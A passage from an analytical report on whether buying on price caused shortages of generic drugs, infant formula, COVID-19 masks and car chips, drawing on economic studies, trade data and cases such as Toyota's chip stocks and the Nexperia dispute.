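By this method, drugs whose production had moved entirely to Asia were 54 per cent more likely to be in shortage, and their shortages lasted 130 days longer. The paper gives the first figure as 54 per cent in the introduction, 56 per cent in the abstract and 54 percentage points in the results. If a drug had a 20 per cent chance of a shortage, an increase of 54 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent, while an increase of 54 percentage points would raise it to 74 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1 to 107 percentage points. An ordinary regression on the same data gives an increase of only 6 percentage points.

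Another weakness of the method is that growing demand in Asia could cause American shortages even if no plant moved, because makers with limited output might sell more of it elsewhere. Dubois, Majewska and Reig (2026), in *Regulated Prices, Global Capacity, and Drug Shortages*, find that conditions in one country affect shortages in another. In French pharmacy sales from 2019 to 2024, higher British prices made French shortages less frequent but larger.

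The direction of Galdin's result is credible because both methods produce it, but its size is uncertain. Galdin still listed the study as a working paper in April 2025.

### Why reliability did not win contracts

Moving a plant abroad is not the same as buying on price, and Galdin connects the two with a model of how drug makers decide. A maker first chooses where to produce, then its price and its output. Afterwards a disruption may destroy part of the output. The chance of a shortage is:

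Pr(shortage) = F(Q / q)

Here Q is the quantity in the maker's contracts, q is the quantity it produces, and F(x) is the probability that less than a share x of its output survives. A maker that has contracts for 100 units and produces 125 can lose a fifth of its output and still deliver. If it produces only 100, any loss causes a shortage. The maker can reduce the risk by producing extra or by choosing a more reliable location, but both cost money, and the extra units may go unsold.

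Whether makers pay for this depends on what buyers reward. Galdin estimated how a supplier's sales respond to its price and to its reliability, measured as the share of the previous year in which it was not short. Buyers responded strongly to price (coefficient −0.611, standard error 0.255), but their response to reliability was indistinguishable from zero (coefficient 0.004, standard error 0.007). If prices are in dollars, a supplier that went from always short to never short would gain about as much business as it would by cutting its price by less than one cent, compared with a median price of $1.10.

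Galdin thinks the main reason is that buyers cannot tell which suppliers are reliable. Manufacturers enter and leave often, supply chains are long, and one purchasing group doesn't know how a supplier treated another group's hospitals. Vizient, the largest group, began paying for the University of Utah's shortage data only in 2021. Wosińska doubts that better information would be enough. The purchasing groups could already demand such data from suppliers, but they earn money only when hospitals buy through their contracts, and hospitals look for the lowest price.

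If buyers lack information, adding reliability scores to a sourcing algorithm's data should change which suppliers win contracts. But if nobody pays the hospital for reliability, its buyers will have little reason to give those scores any weight.

The purchasing groups hold their auctions online, but Galdin did not compare them with paper-based buying at the lowest price, so the results are evidence only about buying on price.

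### Three simulated policies

Galdin used the model to simulate three policies. The first is a tax break for production in the United States, worth up to 20 per cent of revenue. The second lets prices rise during a shortage, in proportion to the missing supply. The third makes manufacturers pay a penalty for units they fail to deliver. The table shows each policy's effects relative to the current situation, as ranges across different strengths of the policy.

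| Policy | Consumer welfare | Patients who go without the drug | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break for US production | +0.5 to +2% | −0.1 to −1.3% | +2 to +13% |
| Higher prices during shortages | +2 to +9% | −0.1 to −4.5% | −90 to +20% |
| Penalties for failing to supply | +30 to +37% | −29 to −48% | −50 to +3% |

The tax break does worst, although politicians have discussed it most. At 10 per cent of revenue, it raises drug prices by about 30 per cent and makes shortages only slightly less likely. Unmet demand grows, because American plants have higher costs and so produce less extra output to cover a disruption. Asian plants produce more extra output in the model, but they also lose a larger share of production when disrupted.

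Letting prices rise gives makers with fragile plants a reason to produce more, because those that can still deliver in a shortage earn more. But it also rewards shortages. Makers in the United States and other rich countries expect small losses, so they would hold back supply to benefit from the higher price.

Penalties raise prices by only 5 to 15 per cent and have by far the largest benefit. They also increase concentration, because makers that often fail lose business or leave. In this simulation, supply improves as it becomes more concentrated because the remaining makers are the reliable ones. A buyer who wants fewer shortages should therefore be careful about treating lower concentration, as measured by the HHI, as a goal in itself.

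The model behind these figures takes makers' decisions to enter a market as given, so it may understate how many would stop bidding if they faced a penalty. Even in the simulation, penalties above about one and a half times a maker's expected revenue no longer reduce shortages.

### Separating price from other causes

Cheap drugs run short more often than expensive ones. Wosińska cites a report by IQVIA, a company that sells data to the drug industry, in which 11 per cent of drugs priced under $1 were in shortage, compared with 1 per cent of those priced at $500 or more. Premier, a purchasing group, reported in 2022 that 42 per cent of its contracted drugs priced at $3 or less per vial were in shortage, compared with 6 per cent of those above $10. These comparisons exaggerate the effect of price, because cheap drugs also tend to be old and expensive ones are often still under patent.

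Dubois and colleagues offer better evidence that price itself matters. They estimate that higher French prices reduce both the probability and the size of shortages in France, and that targeted increases for antipsychotics could reduce shortages substantially at limited cost. However, the French government regulates these prices, so the result concerns low prices in general rather than tenders in particular.

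Most shortages have an immediate cause other than price. According to Wosińska, failures in manufacturing quality, such as contamination, led to 62 per cent of American shortages between 2013 and 2017 and 46 per cent in 2022. Low prices can still contribute, because a maker with thin margins may employ fewer quality inspectors or put off repairs. Investigators have traced some shortages to plants from the 1960s that had hardly changed since. How often quality failures occur also depends on the regulator. The FDA inspected American plants every two and a half years on average, and those in Asia about every 14 years. Some of what Galdin measures as the effect of moving production abroad is presumably an effect of weaker inspection.

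When one plant supplies a large share of the market, regulators cause a shortage if they close it, but if they are lenient, they weaken the maker's reason to keep up its standards. Wosińska calls this a "too important to fail" problem.

Tablets are less prone to shortages than injectables, although price pressure on them is possibly even greater. Four buying groups purchase over 90 per cent of the generics that American pharmacies sell. Indian plants make 61 per cent of generic tablets and capsules, but only 21 per cent of injectables, which are still largely American-made. This suggests that low prices and distant plants are not enough to cause shortages. Wosińska attributes the difference to makers' ability to switch a tablet line from one drug to another and increase output quickly, and to competition among more companies.

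Injectables must be made in sterile plants, and some production lines can make only one type of product. Makers save money by concentrating production, so a single plant may supply half of the United States' injectable morphine or carboplatin (a cancer drug), or 60 per cent of its one-litre saline bags. No other maker can replace that much output within weeks. Plants in the United States are also at risk. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina plant that made most of the country's intravenous fluids, and hospitals had to ration them.

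Price pressure therefore seems most dangerous where production is hard to restart or move. A buyer using the same lowest-price rule for tablets and injectables could get tolerable results for tablets but repeated shortages of injectables.

### Infant formula in 2022

Infant formula is also difficult to replace. WIC, a public programme that provides food to low-income mothers and young children, buys about half of all the formula sold in the United States. A 1989 law requires states to control the programme's formula costs through competitive bidding or a method that saves at least as much. States usually award a sole-supplier contract. Companies bid the rebate they will pay the state on each can, and the company with the lowest net price becomes the only supplier of standard formula to WIC families in that state, typically for several years. The rebates save the programme well over a billion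 dollars a year.

Economists at the US Department of Agriculture studied supermarket sales from 2004 to 2009 and found that when a manufacturer newly won such a contract, its share of the state's market rose by 74 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from WIC families switching brands, but sales to other families also rose, probably in part because shops gave the contract brand more shelf space.

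In February 2022 Abbott, the largest American producer, recalled several powdered formulas and closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Infants who had consumed its products had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a dangerous bacterium, and inspectors had found *Cronobacter* in the plant. Abbott denied that its formula had caused the infections. By common estimates, the plant made around a fifth of the country's formula. Datasembly, a company that tracks retail data, put the national out-of-stock rate above 40 per cent in early May and above 70 per cent by the end of the month. These rates count missing products, so they overstate how much less formula parents could buy.

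Abbott held the contracts for about half of the infants in WIC, and these contracts made the shortage worse for their families. The families could at first use their benefits only for Abbott's formula, which had disappeared from many shops, and they needed government waivers to buy another brand. Rival companies had planned their output for the states they supplied, and had to increase it at short notice.

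It is less clear that the contracts caused the industry's concentration. Three companies already dominated it in the 1980s, before sole-supplier contracts became standard. Import tariffs and strict rules for new formulas also kept competitors out, and imports supplied only a few per cent of the market. The contracts probably helped preserve this concentration, because a new company must be able to supply a whole state before it can bid, and a company without the contract can reach only a small part of that state's market. But different companies win in different states, so the system has also kept more than one large producer in business.

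Unlike cheap injectables, infant formula is profitable. Producers can afford deep rebates to WIC because other families pay the full retail price. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the failures at the Sturgis plant, and paying producers more would not by itself have given families in Abbott's states a second supplier.

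## How much did price-led sourcing contribute to the COVID-19 shortages?

The infant formula shortage began when one producer failed while demand stayed normal. Masks ran short in early 2020 because demand had risen several times over and governments were keeping masks in their own countries, even though factories were making far more than before the pandemic. Lockdowns also closed factories, though this mattered more for other goods. The mask shortage also arose because buyers depended on a few producing countries and held small stocks, and buying on price can explain only part of this.

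### How many masks the world needed

A surgical mask has at least three layers, with a middle filter of melt-blown polypropylene, a plastic fabric with very fine, electrically charged fibres. Official statistics don't count masks separately, so the OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak* (2020) bases its estimates on press reports and Chinese government statements.

| | Masks per day |
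|---|---|
| World output, 2019 | 22 million |
| Chinese capacity, January 2020 | 20 million |
| Need of health workers, carers and suspected patients worldwide | 40 million |
| Need of Chinese health, manufacturing and transport workers | 240 million |
| Chinese output, end of February 2020 | 116 million |
| Chinese output, end of March 2020 | possibly 200 million |

The world's normal output of masks would have covered little more than half of the medical need, even if only a third of health workers needed them and each used only two a day. Once governments told the general public to wear masks as well, demand in affected countries may have risen to ten times its usual level.

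The location of the factories does not change the total supply. If the 22 million masks a day had come equally from fifty countries, the world would still have had 22 million. The problem was similar for ventilators. According to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*, the world needed about 77,000 in 2019, while estimates for the United States alone in March 2020 ranged from 60,000 to 160,000.

Masks are fairly easy to assemble, and companies such as the carmaker BYD and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn were soon making more than a million a day. The filter fabric was harder to obtain. Few companies made it, because the machinery is expensive, and most potential new mask makers were waiting for fabric. Like the Japanese carmakers in 2011, a hospital with several mask suppliers could therefore still have depended on the few firms that supplied them all. China avoided the worst of the fabric shortage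 by organising 103 companies to increase production.

Trade figures show how much the supply response varied by product. *EU27 regional trade networks for medical products in fight against Covid-19 pandemic* (Markose and Soyyiğit, 2024) gives import values in billions of dollars. The EU figures include trade between member states.

| Product | World, 2019 | World, 2020 | EU, 2019 | EU, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
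| Masks | 12.9 | 76.2 | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| Ventilators | 8.1 | 15.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Paper gowns and similar clothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hand sanitiser | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The value of world mask imports rose almost sixfold, partly because prices rose. In the United States, mask prices rose by 319 per cent from the end of January to the end of February 2020, and a box of 20 respirators (tighter masks that filter finer particles) went from $17 to $70. If prices had doubled on average over the year, a sixfold rise in value would mean about three times as many masks crossed borders.

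### What export bans did

China normally made about half of the world's masks. In January and February its government bought the entire output, including that of Chinese factories owned by the American companies 3M and Honeywell. It also bought masks abroad. OECD's *COVID-19 and international trade* reports that China imported 56 million in one week of January. Other countries could no longer buy from their largest supplier and had to compete with it for the remaining masks.

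*How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2021) found that other foreign suppliers did not immediately replace what the European Union and the United States had bought from China. Many of those suppliers' governments were restricting exports too. By early September 2020, 91 governments had introduced 202 export controls on medical goods and medicines, according to *Chinese whispers* (Evenett, 2020).

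A Swiss hospital that had chosen a German supplier to avoid depending on China would have gained little in the first weeks. McMaster University's *The global effort to tackle the coronavirus face-mask shortage* reports that Germany banned most exports of protective equipment on 4 March and four days later stopped 240,000 masks on their way to Switzerland. Germany lifted its ban on 19 March, after the EU had introduced a system of export licences. Export bans affected suppliers in several countries at once, and a buyer could not have seen that risk from a list of suppliers in different countries. Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and New Zealand did not restrict exports by their own manufacturers, but a buyer could hardly have known this in 2019.

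An export ban moves a shortage from one country to another without reducing the number of masks in the world, at least at first. China's decision in January to hold on to its masks may even have kept them where they were most needed, since it had nearly all the infections. Bans reduce total supply later, when they hold up fabric, machines or packaging that factories elsewhere need.

### Had buyers become too dependent on China?

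Evenett, a trade economist then at the University of St. Gallen, argues that politicians blamed global supply chains for shortages caused by demand and by their own export bans. From 2015 to 2018, no country in Europe or the Americas bought more than half of its imported protective equipment from China. Every G20 country had at least six foreign suppliers that each provided more than 1 per cent of its imports of this equipment.

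Evenett examined 2019 imports of 154 kinds of medical goods and medicines into France, Germany and the United Kingdom. A single country supplied more than half of the imports for 48 of them in France, 35 in Germany and 57 in the United Kingdom. China was that country in at most six cases. More often it was Germany or the United States, which are rarely the cheapest places to manufacture. Much of this concentration therefore probably has causes other than price, such as patents or specialised skills.

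Protective equipment is the exception in Evenett's data. China was the largest foreign supplier to the United States for 54 of 99 such products, and McMaster University reports that more than 90 per cent of masks sold in the United States came from abroad. Evenett's measure also overstates diversification, because a country that provides 1 per cent of a buyer's imports cannot quickly replace one that provides 50 per cent. Import data record the country that ships the finished mask, so they would not show whether masks from different countries depended on the same filter fabric.

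Much mask production moved to China because of low costs, but also because people in East Asia already wore masks against pollution and flu, which gave local factories steady demand. Customs records do not show how hospitals chose their suppliers or whether they used software to do so. The evidence on masks is consistent with the claim that buying on price concentrates supply, but does not test that claim.

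### Did diversified firms do better?

Studies of other industries provide better tests, because they compare firms or sectors that faced the same lockdowns with different supply chains. In *Resilient global supply chains and implications for public policy*, Schwellnus, Haramboure and Samek measured how tighter restrictions on movement abroad affected output at home. The effect was largest in industries with few supplying countries and few supplying firms, where each one-standard-deviation tightening of foreign restrictions reduced output by about 5 per cent on average over a quarter. Restrictions tightened by two standard deviations in spring 2020, so these industries would have lost around 10 per cent of their output.

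The three OECD economists also simulated a shock to Chinese production and found that buying from more countries reduced the loss by up to 25 per cent in the most exposed industries. At that upper limit, a 10 per cent fall in output would become a 7.5 per cent fall, which is a worthwhile improvement but leaves most of the loss. They also estimate that only about 4 per cent of supply chains are both highly concentrated and strategically important, although they admit that their definitions are somewhat arbitrary.

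*Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) uses the timing of China's lockdown, which began in late January 2020, several weeks before those in France and China's other main trading partners. The study covers about 30,000 French firms that both import parts or materials and export products. It compares the roughly 45 per cent that had bought from China in the months before China's lockdown with the rest. It excludes imports of masks and other goods related to COVID-19.

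From February to June, exports of the firms that bought from China fell by 5 per cent relative to those of the other firms, and their sales in France fell by 5.5 per cent. The gap in exports reached 15 per cent in April and had closed by June. Firms mostly coped by temporarily dropping less important customers and markets.

*The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms*, a later summary by Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2024), reports that imports by firms that bought from China fell by 23.1 per cent, 7.4 percentage points more than those of other importers. Imports by firms with no direct Chinese supplier therefore fell about two thirds as much. The remaining third is a rough estimate of China's role, and is probably too low because many of the other firms had suppliers that bought from China.

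Just over 40 per cent of the French firms that bought from China also bought the same main inputs from at least one other country. Their exports fell just as much as those of firms that bought these inputs only from China. One reason is that firms relying on China often found a supplier in another country after the lockdown began. Another is that a firm may appear diversified when it actually buys two products that share a customs category but cannot replace each other. When Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues considered only standardised inputs, which are easier to substitute, diversified firms did better, although the result is statistically weak.

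Firms that could not switch to suppliers outside China suffered more. About 5 per cent of the firms buying from China relied substantially on products for which China accounted for at least 60 per cent of world exports, and their exports fell further than those of the other firms. Other countries may not be able to supply enough of such products to a buyer who wants a second source. Years of buying from the cheapest supplier could produce this dependence on one country.

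Share prices in China also suggest that investors saw a risk in having few suppliers. *The bright side of supplier concentration* cites studies in which firms with concentrated suppliers lost more value during the pandemic. But firms with high and low supplier concentration evidently differed in ways unrelated to the virus, since *Does supplier concentration matter to investors during the COVID-19 crisis* reports that shares in the low-concentration firms had already outperformed the others by 19.2 per cent between 2017 and 2019.

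### Did stocks help?

Inventories protected French exporters better than diversification did. Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues compared firms whose inventories in 2018 were in the top fifth for their industry with firms that held less. Among firms with large inventories, those that bought from China exported about as much as those that did not. The entire fall in exports came from firms with smaller inventories.

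The difference between the two groups was about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The data also combine stocks of parts with stocks of finished goods. A firm with plenty of finished goods can keep exporting for a while without any parts, so the result does not show which kind of stock a buyer should hold.

Stocks also run out. The shock in this study lasted a few months, and by 2021 stocks in French manufacturing had fallen to historically low levels. A firm that had used its stocks to get through spring 2020 was then no better prepared than its competitors for later shortages, including the shortage of computer chips.

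### Price and concentration can point in opposite directions

The clothing industry allows a comparison between buyers that look for the best price each season and buyers that stay with their suppliers. In *Supply chain disruptions and sourcing strategies* (2023), Cajal-Grossi, Del Prete and Macchiavello used customs records from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam to rank the 500 largest buyers by how "relational" and how just-in-time they are. A relational buyer places its orders with a few core suppliers, and a just-in-time buyer takes frequent, small deliveries. H&M and The Gap score high on both measures.

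Purchases by most buyers fell by about 48 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2020, while those by the most relational tenth of buyers fell by only about 13 per cent. The most just-in-time tenth seemed at first to do slightly better than average, but only because many of these buyers were also relational. After accounting for this, Cajal-Grossi and colleagues found no clear benefit from just-in-time buying in the second quarter, and possibly some harm.

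The relational buyers concentrated their purchases among fewer suppliers than the others did, and earlier work in Bangladesh by the same researchers found that such buyers also pay higher prices. So the buyers whose trade held up best had few suppliers but had not chosen them on price alone. Supplier concentration is therefore a poor measure of how much a buyer cares about price. The finding also fits Miroudot's point that long relationships speed up recovery. A rule requiring more suppliers could have broken up the relationships that helped.

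However, this was largely a collapse in demand, as clothes shops closed and many buyers cancelled orders or refused to pay for finished goods. Relational buyers' purchases may have held up because the buyers kept their promises to suppliers, because suppliers made a special effort for them, or both. The groups' purchases had also followed different trends before the pandemic. The study is therefore better evidence that long relationships survive a crisis than that they prevent a shortage.

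### Would domestic supply chains have done better?

*Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (Bonadio, Huo, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) modelled the pandemic's economic effects in 64 countries. It estimated how much labour each industry lost, based on how strict the national lockdown was and how much of the work people could do from home. In the model, about a quarter of the fall in GDP reached countries through global supply chains, which seems to support bringing production home.

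But removing trade in inputs from the model did not generally make countries more resilient. Firms that stop buying foreign parts must buy domestic ones, and lockdowns closed domestic factories too. A country with a strict lockdown could do worse without trade, because its foreign suppliers were less disrupted than those at home. Schwellnus and colleagues similarly found that moving some production home would add very little protection beyond what firms would gain by buying from more countries.

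This is strong evidence against self-sufficiency as a general defence against a pandemic. It is weaker evidence about local events, such as a flood or a fire, because a second country is likely to remain open. The model also describes whole economies, so it cannot show whether an individual hospital would have had more masks with a domestic supplier. A hospital with one may well have had more in March 2020, provided that the supplier could get filter fabric.

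Trade also increased the supply of masks faster than most countries could have alone. China raised its output about tenfold in under three months, while France tripled its own. Bown found that China's exports of protective equipment had mostly resumed by April, and that export volumes of some products over the rest of 2020 were more than double their pre-pandemic levels. Governments helped by easing imports of medical goods and medicines. Evenett counted 228 such measures.

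The concentration of production in China left other countries short in February and March, but then gave them access to an industry large enough to expand quickly. The recovery was incomplete. Bown also found that Chinese export prices stayed very high through 2020, which suggests that buyers still wanted more than factories could make. China could supply the world from April partly because it had brought its own outbreak under control. If it had been the last large country to recover, the same concentration would have prolonged the shortage.

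### What a different buying rule could have covered

Before the pandemic, the most a cautious buyer could reasonably have done was hold a reserve. The OECD reports that masks keep for at least ten years and that a box of 100 cost less than $4 in the United States before the crisis. At 40 million masks a day, a 90-day supply for the world's health workers, carers and suspected patients would have been 3.6 billion masks. These would have cost less than $144 million at that price, plus storage. The world's factories could have made them in about five and a half months of normal production. A reserve that lasted from mid-January to mid-April would have covered most of the time until Chinese exports resumed.

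At the estimated 240 million masks a day, a 90-day supply for the Chinese workers covered by the estimate would have been 21.6 billion masks, or about two years and eight months of the world's normal output. No ordinary buyer would have planned for this, whatever weight it gave to price. The OECD expects that even large reserves could run out in a long crisis, and suggests that governments also arrange in advance for factories to switch to making masks.

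Cost-cutting in a broad sense, including thin stocks, therefore probably explains much of the shortage in hospitals outside China during the first two or three months. It explains little of the shortage among the general public, or of the high prices later in 2020. This division is a judgement, since none of these studies compares hospitals that bought on price with similar hospitals that did not. Choosing the cheapest supplier seems to have mattered less than holding so little stock. A hospital that bought all its masks from the cheapest factory in China could still have had enough in March if it had bought three months' supply in advance.

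## How much did price-led sourcing contribute to the chip shortages?

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began when factories and showrooms closed in early 2020 and carmakers, expecting weak sales, cancelled many of their chip orders. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying more laptops and other electronics, so chipmakers gave the freed capacity to the manufacturers of those products. Car buyers soon returned, and carmakers had to wait behind these other customers for chips.

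### From cancelled orders to idle car plants

US car output had returned to its 2019 level by July 2020, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn’t Over (Yet)* (2022). It fell again from November as parts ran short, and largely stayed below the 2019 level until August 2022.

Chip plants had little room to produce more. They ran at over 90 per cent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for machines that need regular maintenance. By contrast, the Cleveland Fed found that American makers of cars and other transport equipment were using only 68.5 per cent of their capacity in the spring of 2021, 6.7 percentage points less than in 2019.

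Then a winter storm stopped some chip plants in Texas in February 2021, and in March a fire damaged a Japanese plant that was a key supplier to carmakers. Taiwan had a drought, and COVID-19 outbreaks closed factories in several Asian countries. Richter's *Semiconductor Shortage Bites* reported that Ford was cutting its second-quarter production by half.

In late 2021 the American government asked companies about their chip supplies, and more than 150 replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median stock fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* points out that these figures cover only 160 components that companies had named as the hardest to buy.

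The 2019 figure is better evidence of buyers' purchasing choices, because by 2021 they could not have rebuilt their stocks. Median demand for these chips was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. If supply had stayed at its 2019 level, that extra demand would have reduced a 40-day stock to 5 days in about seven months. Buyers therefore had enough stock for a short interruption but not for a long shortage.

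Estimates of lost car output vary widely because they measure different things. The Chicago Fed puts the worldwide loss from 2020 to 2022 at over 35 million vehicles, measured against the 2019 production rate. But this includes losses from the spring 2020 lockdowns and shortages of other parts, and relies on a forecast for late 2022. The U.S. Department of Commerce figure for 2021 alone is a better guide to the effect of the chip shortage. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles than expected that year, around 9 per cent of a normal year's output. For North America, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) cites an estimate of 2.3 million.

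### Why so few plants make the chips

A new chip plant can cost more than $10 billion and take three to five years to start production. Its owner has to spread that cost over a huge number of chips, and few companies know how to run such a plant well, so even a buyer that ignored price would find few suppliers.

Several brands of chip may also come from the same plant. In early 2021 the research firm IHS Markit estimated that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 70 per cent of car microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as brakes and windows. Most of the chip brands that carmakers know design these parts and pay TSMC to make some or all of them. As with the Japanese carmakers' suppliers in 2011, buying from three brands would still have left carmakers dependent on the same company one tier up.

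Price probably had more influence on chipmakers' choice of which chips to invest in. About 95 per cent of the more than 1,000 chips in an average petrol car use older designs known to withstand heat, cold and vibration. These "mature" chips are mostly cheap and earn their makers low returns. According to analysts cited by the Chicago Fed, capacity for them was growing by 2 per cent a year, compared with more than 10 per cent for chips overall. At that rate, capacity grows by about 8 per cent in four years, but the number of chips in each car doubled between 2017 and 2021.

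Carmakers may have helped keep these returns low. They bought only about 8.6 per cent of the world's chips in 2021, but they were the largest customers for some types, including analog chips, which handle signals such as voltage and sound. The Chicago Fed writes that this position historically let them dictate terms to suppliers, but it does not test whether carmakers' price demands caused the low investment. Old, mass-produced designs would tend to be cheap anyway, and chipmakers could earn more from advanced chips whatever carmakers paid.

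The cancelled orders are closer to a purchasing choice. If a carmaker and its supplier had made long-term commitments to buy and deliver chips, the carmaker would probably have kept more of its share of the supplier's capacity in 2020. However, this would only have moved the shortage to other buyers, as export bans did with masks. Long commitments increase total supply only if chipmakers receive them early enough to build more plants.

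None of this shows that sourcing software caused the shortage. Carmakers mostly bought finished electronic units from suppliers such as Bosch, which bought the chips. The Department of Commerce found that buyers did not always know where their chips came from, so their software could hardly have accounted for the chips' origin.

### Toyota's chip stocks

Toyota, which is famous for just-in-time production, had made an exception for chips. The 2011 earthquake closed a plant owned by Renesas, a major Japanese maker of car chips, and Toyota needed about six months to return its production outside Japan to normal. It then listed about 500 parts and materials that needed a more secure supply. Reuters reported in March 2021 that Toyota required suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips, depending on delivery times. In return, it gave back part of the annual price cuts it demanded from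 them.

In early 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and Honda slowed or stopped production because they lacked chips. Toyota said it expected no significant disruption. That year it sold more cars in the United States than General Motors, which had led the market since 1931.

The protection did not last. In August 2021 Toyota announced that it would cut its planned September production by about 40 per cent, or roughly 360,000 vehicles. COVID-19 had closed parts factories in Southeast Asia, and chips were also running short. How long a stock lasts depends on how much of the supply is missing. Four months' worth of chips lasts four months if deliveries stop, but 20 months if they fall by a fifth. A stock of chips does not help a factory that is waiting for a different part.

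Toyota's success in early 2021 was probably not due to its stocks alone, because it also has long relationships with suppliers and knows more about chips than most carmakers do. But it was clearly right to build those stocks before the shortage. When a supplier has spare capacity, the chips it makes for storage add to the total supply, whereas a company that starts to build a stock during a shortage takes chips from other buyers.

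### What a missing chip costs

Carmakers usually cannot sell a car that is missing even one chip. Some analysts estimate that the industry lost more than $210 billion in revenue in 2021 on vehicles it could not build, or about $26,000 per vehicle. The lost profit was smaller, because carmakers saved on steel, tyres and other parts for those vehicles. Even so, the lost profit on each one could be thousands of times the price of the missing chip.

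Suppose a plant builds 1,000 cars a day for 250 days a year and earns $5,000 on each, after subtracting the costs it would avoid by not building it. Every car needs one $1 chip and one $3,000 engine. The plant holds five days' stock of each, and either supplier might fail for 20 working days. Holding stock costs 20 per cent of its value a year.

| | Chip | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $250,000 | $750 million |
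| Loss if the supplier fails for 20 days | $75 million | $75 million |
| Yearly cost of holding 15 more days' stock | $3,000 | $9 million |

The plant spends 3,000 times as much on engines as on chips, but loses the same amount if either supplier fails. A purchasing department that ranks parts by spending would study the engine contract and give the chip little attention. The chip should count as a bottleneck item in Kraljic's scheme, but it would get that label only if somebody had checked how many suppliers could supply a replacement.

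If each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year for either part. Another 15 days' stock would prevent that loss, but it would cost $3,000 for chips and six times what it saves for engines. The parts ranked lowest by spending are often the cheapest to protect.

The example makes the case for holding stocks look stronger than it is in two ways. Some customers will wait, so part of the $75 million is only delayed. Cars also contain many chips, and holding 15 more days' stock of 1,000 different $1 chips would cost $3 million a year. The extra stock would still be worthwhile if the chance of a missing chip stopping the plant for that long were above 4 per cent a year. If two thirds of the lost sales were only delayed, the chance would have to be above 12 per cent.

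### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico.

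Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia made many of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Germany and Britain, then sent them to Dongguan for assembly and testing. A German carmaker could therefore depend on the Dongguan plant even when it bought from Nexperia, a Dutch company, and used chips whose wafers were made in Hamburg.

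The cause was political, not a plant fire or a jump in demand. In early November, Chaiyaporn (2025) reported in *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* that exports from the Chinese sites were about to restart under a truce between Washington and Beijing. But the export ban would have done much less harm if Nexperia had spread its assembly over several countries.

Buying on price may have contributed to this dependence. Assembling chips is cheap in China, and a supplier that sells parts for cents has to keep its costs low. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers must test and approve a new supplier before switching, which is expensive and can take months. According to the Chicago Fed, they have to do this for each product and each manufacturing site. If a carmaker spends only a few thousand dollars a year on a part, approving a second source may cost more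 than the part does, and a department that looks only at spending would be unlikely to propose it.

Nexperia has remained split since then, and it is suing Wingtech and others for damages it estimates at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Its Chinese operations began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) reported that by August 2026 they were moving further away from the European plants, which could leave the company with two separate supply chains. This could give carmakers a second source for some parts, but the carmakers would first have to approve any new site.

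In November 2026, Nexperia again could not deliver enough chips, this time because demand was too high. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) quotes Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, as saying the company was "totally oversubscribed". Some competitors had moved capacity from cheap chips to products for AI data centres. Tilger added that investment in the older technology had lagged for years, which fits the slow growth in capacity before the pandemic.

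### The memory shortage

Data centres have caused a larger shortage of memory chips. AI systems need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked, connected memory chips, and manufacturers earn more from it than from the ordinary memory in cars and laptops. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, published by the American policy institute CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70 per cent of all memory chips made in 2026.

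Demand started this memory shortage, and the concentration of supply is prolonging it. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, control about 95 per cent of supply. Even if they had equal shares, the HHI would be about 3,000. New plants cost $15 billion to $20 billion and take years to build, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, so the shortage could last until at least 2027. American security restrictions also discourage companies from using chips from China's CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of this type of memory.

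A carmaker that had split its orders among the three large suppliers would have gained little, because all three have moved capacity to supplying data centres. This is a common shock even though no plant has stopped. Long-term contracts for fixed quantities would have helped individual carmakers more, but left fewer chips for other buyers.

So far most carmakers have paid more rather than stopped production. Higher memory prices have added about €2 billion to Bosch's costs worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*. The Chinese carmaker BYD has raised the price of its driver-assistance system by 20 per cent (Morales, 2026, *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*). In December 2026 the Chinese news site 观察者网 cited a forecast that competition for chips will add $300 to the average cost of a new car in 2027 (*AI数据中心挤占产能，全球车企再临缺芯风险*).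 Subaru, however, has had to stop its only American plant for three days because it lacked some chips.

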